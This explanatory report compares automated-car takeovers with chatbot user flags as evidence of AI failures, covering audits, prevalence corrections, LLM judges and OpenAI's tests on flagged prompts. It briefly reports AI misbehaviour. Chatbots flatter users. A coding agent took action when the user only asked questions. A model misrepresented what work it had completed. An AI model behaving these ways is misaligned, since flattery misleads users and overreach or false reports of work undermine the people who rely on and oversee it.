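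Avoiding contact doesn't prove that the car drove well. It could run a red light at an empty junction, or cut in front of another driver who, in the simulation, brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. Waymo also looked for near misses, but its published counts cover only contacts.

A contact also doesn't prove that the car drove badly. Other people had made errors or broken road rules in nearly all of the 47 events, and Waymo's definition of contact included a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. A reviewer therefore needs a standard for good driving that considers more than whether there was contact.

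Waymo ran each replay with the software the car was using at the time, so the results describe its 2019 cars. A good score from its latest software would have been misleading, because engineers had improved that software partly by studying these takeovers. A chatbot developer would make this mistake by fixing the answers users had flagged and then estimating the new failure rate from those same conversations.

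### California's new reporting rule

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing automated cars, used to require companies to report disengagements every year. In 2026 it replaced this with a requirement to report takeovers caused by system failures. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving.

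Commenters had asked for the change so that companies would not have to report routine takeovers unrelated to safety. The department agreed. It wrote that the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, and argued that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The old rule was narrower. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation only if the company detected a failure of the technology or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Taking over to park the car at the end of a shift met neither condition. Waymo seems to have read the rule the same way, because Schwall and colleagues noted in 2020 that they used "disengagement" more broadly than California did.

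The department's description may be closer to what companies reported than to what the rule required. Whether safety "requires" a takeover is a matter of judgement, so a company worried about under-reporting might include every precautionary takeover.

To see how much the definition matters, suppose test drivers take over 1,000 times. In 900 cases the reason is routine, and in 80 the driver takes over as a precaution but the car would have coped. In 15, a car with no technical fault makes a dangerous misjudgement, and in five a sensor or computer fails.

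| Rule | Takeovers to report |
|---|---|
| Old rule, as the department describes it | 1,000 |
| Old rule, as written | 20, or 100 if the company counts every precaution |
| New rule | 5, or 20 if a misjudgement counts as a malfunction |

The difference between 5 and 20 is the most worrying. If "malfunction" means only a technical fault, the new rule leaves out cases where a car correctly detects an oncoming lorry but turns in front of it anyway. For a chatbot, this would be like counting server crashes and ignoring wrong answers. The department may not intend such a narrow reading, since it says it wants data on safety-critical failures. It will also collect other data more often and can ask companies about particular incidents.

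Under both rules, the company decides which of its own takeovers to report. Chatbot developers likewise decide which complaints count as failures, so a fall in reported takeovers or failures means little unless the definition has stayed the same.

### Tesla's compulsory question

Tesla asks drivers why they took over. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, the question used to disappear after a few seconds. Since late April 2026, it has stayed on the screen until the driver chooses a reason or records a voice note.

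The first version offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla soon replaced "Other" with "Navigation", because owners had no good way to report route problems, and renamed "Comfort" to "Discomfort". It also shrank the window, which had covered controls such as the heating. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) reports that drivers can now answer later but still can't swipe the question away.

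A compulsory question is useful mainly because it also gets answers from people who wouldn't volunteer them, but those people may choose anything. Electrek reports that several drivers tap a random option to clear the screen. Ro (2026), in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, describes the same habit but may be relying on the same drivers.

There is also no option for "nothing was wrong". TeslaMagz reports that many owners therefore choose "Preference" when they take over for a manoeuvre that FSD can't do, even if they have no complaint. All of this is anecdotal, and there seem to be no published figures on how many answers are careless.

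Even modest carelessness could matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 takeovers are critical. If the question is optional, 40% of drivers answer after a critical takeover and 10% after any other, and their answers are always correct. If it is compulsory, everyone answers, but 20% choose one of the four options at random.

| | Optional question | Compulsory question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,150 | 10,000 |
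| Critical takeovers marked "Critical" | 200 | 425 |
| Other takeovers marked "Critical" | 0 | 475 |
| Precision of "Critical" | 100% | 47% |
| Recall of "Critical" | 40% | 85% |
| "Critical" as a share of all answers | 17% | 9% |

The compulsory question identifies more than twice as many critical takeovers and gives a better estimate of their true share, which is 5%. But fewer than half of the cases marked "Critical" are actually critical takeovers.

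The damage depends on which option careless drivers choose. If they all tapped "Preference", every "Critical" label would be right, but 100 critical takeovers would be mislabeled as preferences.

Adding a "nothing was wrong" option and a way to skip the question would probably improve the data. Drivers already skip it by pressing the microphone button twice, which sends an empty voice note. An empty note is better for Tesla than a random answer because nobody would mistake it for the reason the driver took over.

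Electrek and Ro also object that the question appears just after a takeover, when the driver should be watching the road. Chatbot users face no such danger, but a compulsory form could reduce the feedback a developer receives, because users who dislike the form can stop pressing thumbs-down. That is less of a risk with takeovers, because a driver who needs to take over will do so whatever question follows.

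In its release notes of 23 September, Tesla still asks drivers to select a reason but doesn't say whether they can dismiss the question. In November, Tesla claimed that version 15 of FSD had reduced critical interventions 25-fold. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company didn't give the starting rate or the driving conditions. If Tesla used drivers' own answers to decide which interventions were critical, part of the drop could also come from drivers choosing a different option.

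### How the two kinds of feedback differ

| | Automated cars | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A trained operator or the car's owner, who is supposed to watch constantly | Anyone, including people who asked because they didn't know the answer |
| What they risk | Injury or death within seconds | Often only wasted time, but sometimes money, health or a relationship |
| How often they act | At least once every 210 miles on average in Waymo's 2019 tests | Thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns with Google's coding assistant |
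| How soon harm shows | Usually at once | At once for a broken formula, hours later for a pharmacy's opening times, perhaps never for bad advice |
| Whether someone must simulate the outcome | Yes, if the takeover prevented it | No for the answer, which is in the log, though its effects may be unknown |

Drivers take over for their own benefit. Someone who sees the car drifting towards a barrier will grab the wheel whether or not the company learns about it. But a thumbs-down doesn't correct the chatbot's answer, so a user who notices an error has little reason to give one.

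People therefore probably act on nearly all the dangerous driving they notice, but on very few of the chatbot failures they notice. As a result, a company with attentive test drivers mainly has to remove false alarms, while a chatbot developer also has to find the many failures that nobody flagged. Waymo's replays help remove false alarms, but they can't help find unflagged failures because they start from a takeover.

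A takeover also stops the car before it reaches the cyclist, so the company has to work out what the car would have done. Similarly, when a user interrupts an AI agent, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done next. But an ordinary chatbot answer is complete when the user reacts to it, and a reviewer can read what the user read. If a recipe for someone with a nut allergy includes almonds, the reviewer can see the failure without a simulation.

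The reviewer usually can't see what happened next. The user may have left out the almonds, or cooked the dish for someone else. A simulation wouldn't help much. Waymo had to predict only a few seconds of braking and steering, but the effects of a chatbot's advice can depend on months of decisions by several people.

Replaying old cases is still useful for testing new software. Waymo adds takeovers to a library of scenarios and runs later versions through them, and a chatbot developer can do the same with flagged conversations. But in long conversations, the user's recorded replies don't change in response to the new chatbot, which is the same problem as with the driver behind the simulated car. Suppose a user wants a present for their father, the old chatbot suggests a drill, and the user replies, "He already has one." If the new chatbot suggests a book, the recorded reply no longer makes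 sense.

The developer can avoid this by testing only the next answer, as Anthropic did when it had newer models continue old conversations. To test a whole conversation, the developer needs another model to play the user, so the result depends on how realistic that model is, as Waymo's results depended on its model of other drivers.

### When nobody objects

A driver who doesn't take over may be satisfied with the car, or may be looking at a phone. Even an attentive driver can miss a failure that has no immediate consequence, such as exceeding a temporary speed limit. A quiet journey is weaker evidence that the car drove well than that it avoided a serious crash, which is hard to miss. Silence from a chatbot user is weaker evidence still, because a user can follow harmful advice and never connect the result with the chatbot.

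Detecting rare failures also takes a lot of driving. Waymo's tests with operators produced about one real or simulated contact every 130,000 miles. At that rate, a car would complete 65,000 miles without a contact about 60% of the time, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety.

Companies can also make the absence of feedback less informative by rewarding it. In May 2026, Tesla added a counter that shows the distance driven since the last intervention, and FSD also displays the driver's longest streak. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3* quotes Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warning that the display "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". This is one person's concern, not a measured effect. If he is right, takeovers could become rarer without any improvement in the car.

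People also choose when to use the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of the company's case for approval in Europe, compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road. But Tesla warns that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. For example, a driver who never uses FSD in snow will never have to take over from it there. Similarly, someone who has learned not to trust a chatbot's arithmetic may stop asking it to add things up, and complaints about arithmetic will fall even though the chatbot hasn't improved.

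Tesla partly addresses this by testing on fixed routes that it chooses in six European cities. A chatbot developer can likewise test with a fixed set of questions, though users will always ask things that aren't in it.

Cars have no close counterpart to flattery, but they can learn habits that their drivers like and other people wouldn't. According to Nedelea, version 15 of FSD can slow down for a speed camera, but if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, it remembers that preference. The person giving the feedback may be content while someone else bears the risk, as with a flattering chatbot.

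But drivers who override the car at a speed camera can see how fast they are going, and the speed limit doesn't depend on what they like. A chatbot's flattery makes users more confident that they are right, so it can change the judgement the developer relies on. Months of smooth driving might similarly lead a car's owner to stop watching the road. Even then, if the car misjudges a gap, it can cause a collision that the owner can't ignore, whereas someone whose chatbot praised a weak business plan may lose their savings and blame the economy rather than the chatbot.

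## Estimating failure rates and choosing what to review

In the worked example with 10 million answers, the developer could see 13,600 flags but didn't know that 500,000 answers had failed. Auditing 2,500 answers is enough to estimate the number of failures.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged answers

The developer picks 500 flagged answers and 2,000 unflagged ones at random. Reviewers judge them all against the stated standard, without knowing which ones users flagged.

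| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 13,600 | 9,986,400 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 221 | 99 |
| Failure rate | 44.2% | 4.95% |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 6,000 | 494,000 |

The last row gives each failure rate multiplied by the size of its group. Together, the two groups contain about 500,000 failures, or 5% of all answers. Users flagged about 6,000 of them, so recall is 1.2%. Unlike Morandi and Viswanathan's topic reweighting, this estimate doesn't require the developer to know who votes or why.

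A different sample of 2,000 unflagged answers would contain a few more or fewer failures by chance. The standard error of the rate is √(0.0495 × 0.9505 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, and a 95% range extends roughly twice that far in each direction. The unflagged failure rate is therefore probably between 4% and 6%, so the total is between about 400,000 and 600,000 failures, and recall is between 1.0% and 1.5%. Halving the range would require reviewing 8,000 unflagged answers.

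Reviewing more flagged answers would hardly narrow the estimate of total failures, because flagged answers contain only about 1% of the failures. The developer needs the flagged sample to measure precision, because if all 2,500 answers had come from the full 10 million, only three or four would have had a flag.

The 4% to 6% range accounts only for random sampling error. If reviewers wrongly failed 1% of sound answers, those mistakes would make up 19 of the 99 failures. Answers that reviewers can't judge, like the one about an employment contract stored online, could have an even larger effect. If reviewers couldn't judge another 60 of the 2,000 answers, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 8%.

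Some conversations are also off limits. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached. An audit with the same exclusions could estimate the failure rate for typed questions precisely, but it would not measure how often the chatbot fails at summarizing uploaded contracts.

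### Correcting the flag rate with a formula

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. They often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the derivation, which carries over directly to flags:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

- p is the true failure rate, which the developer wants to know.
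- a is the apparent rate, here the share of all answers that users flag.
- Se is sensitivity, the share of failures that users flag, which is the same as recall.
- Sp is specificity, the share of sound answers that users don't flag.

Flags come from failures and from sound answers, so a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Solving this for p gives the formula.

In the example, a is 0.00136, Se is 0.012 and Sp is 0.9992. The numerator is 0.00056 and the denominator is 0.0112, which gives the correct failure rate of 5%. But the result depends heavily on specificity, so the next table varies Sp and keeps a and Se fixed.

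| Specificity | Flags per 10,000 sound answers | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 6 | 6.7% |
| 0.9992 | 8 | 5.0% |
| 0.9990 | 10 | 3.3% |
| 0.9985 | 15 | −1.3% |

Two more flags per 10,000 sound answers cut the estimate by a third, and seven more make it negative, which is impossible.

The correction is sensitive to small errors because users flag 1.2% of failed answers and 0.08% of sound ones, a difference of only 1.12 percentage points. Dividing by this difference, 0.0112, multiplies any error in the numerator by about 89. If users flagged failed and sound answers equally often, the denominator would be zero and flags would carry no information about the failure rate.

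The developer also has to estimate Se and Sp. Measuring specificity to within two flags per 10,000 would take about 77,000 randomly chosen sound answers. The two-group audit estimates both values with far less work, but it already gives the failure rate, and putting its values into the formula just returns the same 5%.

The formula is therefore useful mainly for estimating a new month's failure rate from an old audit, which assumes that users' habits haven't changed. Suppose a news story about chatbot errors makes people flag an extra two sound answers in every 10,000. The failure rate is still 5%, but the formula gives 6.7% because it uses last month's specificity.

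The correction works better with an LLM judge, which gives a verdict on every answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to such judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of answers that people have also labelled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an automatic judge looking for similar pairs of review comments had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. If a judge that accurate marked 8% of a chatbot's answers as failures, the corrected rate would be 5.7%. Lowering its specificity by a full percentage point would change that to 4.6%, a smaller distortion than a 0.02-point change caused with flags.

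Even a judge can miss too many defects for the correction to work. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with about 20% recall that checked a company's transaction agent. In the main batch, it flagged no defects, though human reviewers confirmed 23. That makes *a* zero, so the formula can't return anything above zero, however many defects there are.

Published margins of error can also be too narrow, because the correction treats Se and Sp as known when researchers have only estimated them (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020, *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and new plausible values of Se and Sp. The middle 95% of the results form the range.

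Another method avoids the division by starting with the failure rate that people found in a random audit, then adjusting it slightly if the automatic signal was more or less common in the audit than in all traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) covers one version, PPI++, which chooses the size of the adjustment to reduce random error, so a weak signal has little influence. In the invented deployment, using flags would improve a random audit of 2,000 answers about as much as reviewing nine more answers.

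### Failures too rare for a random audit

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers happens 1,000 times in 10 million. Yet a random sample of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing no such failure. The developer would need to review about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding none in 2,000 is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or 15,000 failures in 10 million answers.

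Flags can help if the failure is conspicuous. If the chatbot suddenly answers in the wrong language and 20% of affected users flag it, 200 of the 13,600 flags will be for that failure, and a review of 500 flags will probably include about seven of them. If only 1.2% of affected users flag it, there will be 12 flags, and the review will probably miss them all.

The developer can also review only the kinds of answers where the failure is likely. Suppose a chatbot sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams, but only in answers about medicine doses, which make up 1% of traffic. The 1,000 failures are then spread over 100,000 answers instead of 10 million. A random review of 500 dose answers would find about five failures. Since the developer reviewed one in 200 dose answers, multiplying five by 200 gives the correct total of 1,000.

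This is a form of stratified sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest it for OpenAI's own tests, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. But someone first has to suspect that the chatbot gets dose questions wrong. A single detailed report from a nurse might be enough to raise that suspicion, though it couldn't be used to estimate a failure rate.

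### A mixed review queue

Because each source finds different failures, a team that can review 1,000 conversations a week should draw on several. One reasonable split would be:

| Source | Reviews | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations, chosen at random | 300 | Finding failures that users noticed, and measuring precision |
| Unflagged conversations, chosen at random | 500 | Estimating the failure rate, and finding failures that nobody noticed |
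| Highly praised conversations | 200 | Finding flattery and false claims that pleased the user |

Reports of serious harm should skip this queue and go straight to a reviewer. The right split of reviews depends on what the team knows least about. After a big change to the model, for example, the team might shift more reviews to the random unflagged group, because the old estimate of the failure rate no longer applies.

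Praised conversations need their own group because random sampling will find few of them. The group could include conversations with a thumbs-up or warm thanks, especially those where the user asked for personal advice or the chatbot said it had completed a booking. Most will be fine, but reviewers will catch the failures only if their standard covers sycophancy.

An LLM judge can screen many more conversations and pass the suspicious ones to people. But it shouldn't replace the random group, because it misses some errors that users catch.

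The next step is to group the confirmed failures by what triggers them. Wrong opening hours for a pharmacy, a museum and a swimming pool belong to three topics, but they may share a trigger. In each case, the user may have asked about a public holiday and the chatbot gave the normal hours. The team can test this by asking the same questions about an ordinary Tuesday. If only the holiday answers are wrong, it can search the logs for other questions that mention holidays and review a sample.

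OpenAI did something similar for its coding agent before releasing GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, an automatic monitor marked cases of bad behaviour. The company then grouped them by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the marked cases. Such groups are much more useful to an engineer than a slightly higher overall rate. In one that had become more common, for example, the model took action when the user was only asking questions.

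The size of a group in the queue can be a very poor guide to how many failures it represents. In the 2,500-answer audit, each flagged answer stood for 27 others like it, while each unflagged one stood for about 5,000. A trigger behind 40 of the flagged failures would therefore account for about 1,100 failures in the whole deployment. A trigger behind four of the unflagged failures would account for about 20,000, though an estimate from four cases is very rough.

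### When a change in the flag rate is informative

Developers often compare flags before and after releasing a new version. Halving the number of failures in the example would reduce flags from 13,600 to 10,800. But flags could also fall by the same amount if the failure rate stayed at 5% and users disliked fewer sound answers, perhaps because the new version was friendlier.

Reviewing a sample of flags from each version can distinguish these explanations. Precision falls to 28% if failures halved, as in the worked example, and rises to 56% if only false alarms fell. But the new version might fail just as often in ways that are harder to notice. Flags and precision would then fall much as they do when the model improves, and only an audit of unflagged answers would reveal the difference.

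The comparison is more informative if the developer assigns users to the two versions at random and runs both at the same time, with the same feedback buttons. Otherwise, a difference in flags may come from changes in the users, their requests or the news. With a million answers per version and about 1,360 flags each, a difference of up to about 100 flags could easily be due to chance. Chance differences can be larger if a few people flag many answers, which is another reason to count accounts instead of flags.

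Comparing failure rates from one month to the next is risky even when the rates are not based on user votes. Williams and colleagues used an automatic grader to track 20 kinds of bad behaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions and other settings after release.

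A rise in flags about one fault, such as garbled text, is easier to interpret than a change in the total number of flags, because friendliness is unlikely to explain the rise. A large rise in the total is at least a good reason to start an audit. A fall in the total is weaker evidence, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

### OpenAI's tests on prompts that users flagged

Developers can also use flagged conversations to test new models. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and checks how often a new model makes factual errors in the same situations. When it launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran similar tests on later models.

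| New model | Compared with | Individual claims | Whole answers | Repeating the error a user flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely to be false | 18% less likely to contain an error | n/a |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% more likely to be correct | 3% less likely to contain an error | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | n/a | Slightly fewer errors | Significantly less often |
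| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | n/a | Substantially fewer errors | Significantly less often |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). VentureBeat reported that in another OpenAI test based on user feedback, a smaller model, GPT-5.3 Instant, had 22.5% fewer hallucinations than its predecessor when it could search the web.

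The figures for claims and whole answers can differ a lot because models write answers of different lengths. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more factual claims per answer than GPT-5.4. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per answer, 2% of them are false, and the errors are independent. A third of its answers then contain an error. If its successor gets 1.54% of claims wrong but makes 25 per answer, 32% of its answers still contain an error. Someone who relies on every line of an answer is therefore only slightly less likely to encounter an error, even though the successor is more accurate per claim.

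The 23% figure for GPT-5.5 is also odd. Taken literally, it means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because accuracy can't go above 100%. OpenAI may have meant that the new model's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong.

These tests use conversations in which an earlier model had trouble, so OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary traffic. The tests don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use.

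OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an apparently separate figure of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't identify this benchmark as the test on flagged conversations. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed the two figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication, then changed them back. OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimates and that most evaluations vary by a few points.

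Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items for this benchmark. With 500 items, a score of 4.2% would have a margin of error of 1.8 points, so 2% would be just outside it. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the change.

### Why old failures flatter a new model

A test built from an old model's failures can make a new model look better even if it isn't. For example, the two models might each make 600 errors on the same 10,000 prompts. Each fails half the time on the same 1,000 hard prompts, and always fails on another 100 that the other model gets right. Both answer all the remaining prompts correctly.

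The developer collects the 600 prompts on which the old model failed and uses them as a test.

| Answers to the 600 prompts | Errors |
|---|---|
| Old model's original answers | 600 |
| Old model's fresh answers | 350 |
| New model's fresh answers | 250 |

Compared with the original answers, the new model seems to have eliminated 58% of the errors. Much of this reduction is luck, an effect known as regression to the mean. The old model happened to fail on 500 of the hard prompts, and it would get about half of them right on a second attempt.

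Getting fresh answers from both models removes that advantage, and the apparent improvement shrinks to 29%. This 29% remains because the test contains all 100 of the old model's weak spots and none of the new model's. Only prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures would show that the two are equally good.

OpenAI says in its system cards that the scores for older models come from recent versions of them, which suggests that it compares newly generated answers. The remaining bias depends on which models people were using when they flagged the errors, and OpenAI identifies these only as "prior models". If people were using GPT-5.2, the test was biased in favor of GPT-5.4. If they were using a model older than both, the bias is probably smaller, but GPT-5.2 may still have shared more of that model's weaknesses than GPT-5.4 did.

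This problem especially affects the measure of repeated errors, because a new model can avoid an old mistake by making a different one. That might partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Some users will also have flagged true statements, and unless someone checks the flags first, a model that repeats one of these statements will be counted as repeating an error.

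These tests are still good for checking whether a known problem is fixed, and a 33% improvement is probably too large to come entirely from selection. But the improvement in ordinary use could be much smaller.

### Fresh answers to ordinary requests

Williams and colleagues tested an alternative that uses a random sample of recent, ordinary conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next answer. They then used an automatic grader to count the bad answers and forecast the failure rate. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

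The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts from ordinary conversations got the direction right in 12 of those cases, and the older tests did so in seven.

That gap overstates the difference a little. Three of the six misses were for extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score is nine out of ten against seven. The comparison also concerns prohibited content, so it doesn't directly show how well flagged prompts predict factual errors.

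The evidence on facts is less favorable to both methods. In real traffic, the grader found fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 answers by GPT-5.2 and 322 by GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted a fall to 127, and OpenAI's test on flagged prompts had shown GPT-5.4 making fewer false claims. The increase doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 was less accurate, because the category covers less than 1% of answers and so can't include every factual mistake, users may have asked different things, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the grader has relatively low precision for this category. But it does show that a good result on selected prompts doesn't guarantee a good result in everyday use.

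Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which were also a risk in Waymo's replays. Simulating both models and comparing the results can reduce the problem, because some of the distortion cancels out. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.5 conversations, and predicted about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting what work it had completed.

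To check whether failures have become less common, a developer can do the same with human reviewers, who shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, the developer would need about 6,700 answers from each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

Outsiders can try a rougher version with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of OpenAI's private data, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. But WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people now ask chatbots for different things.
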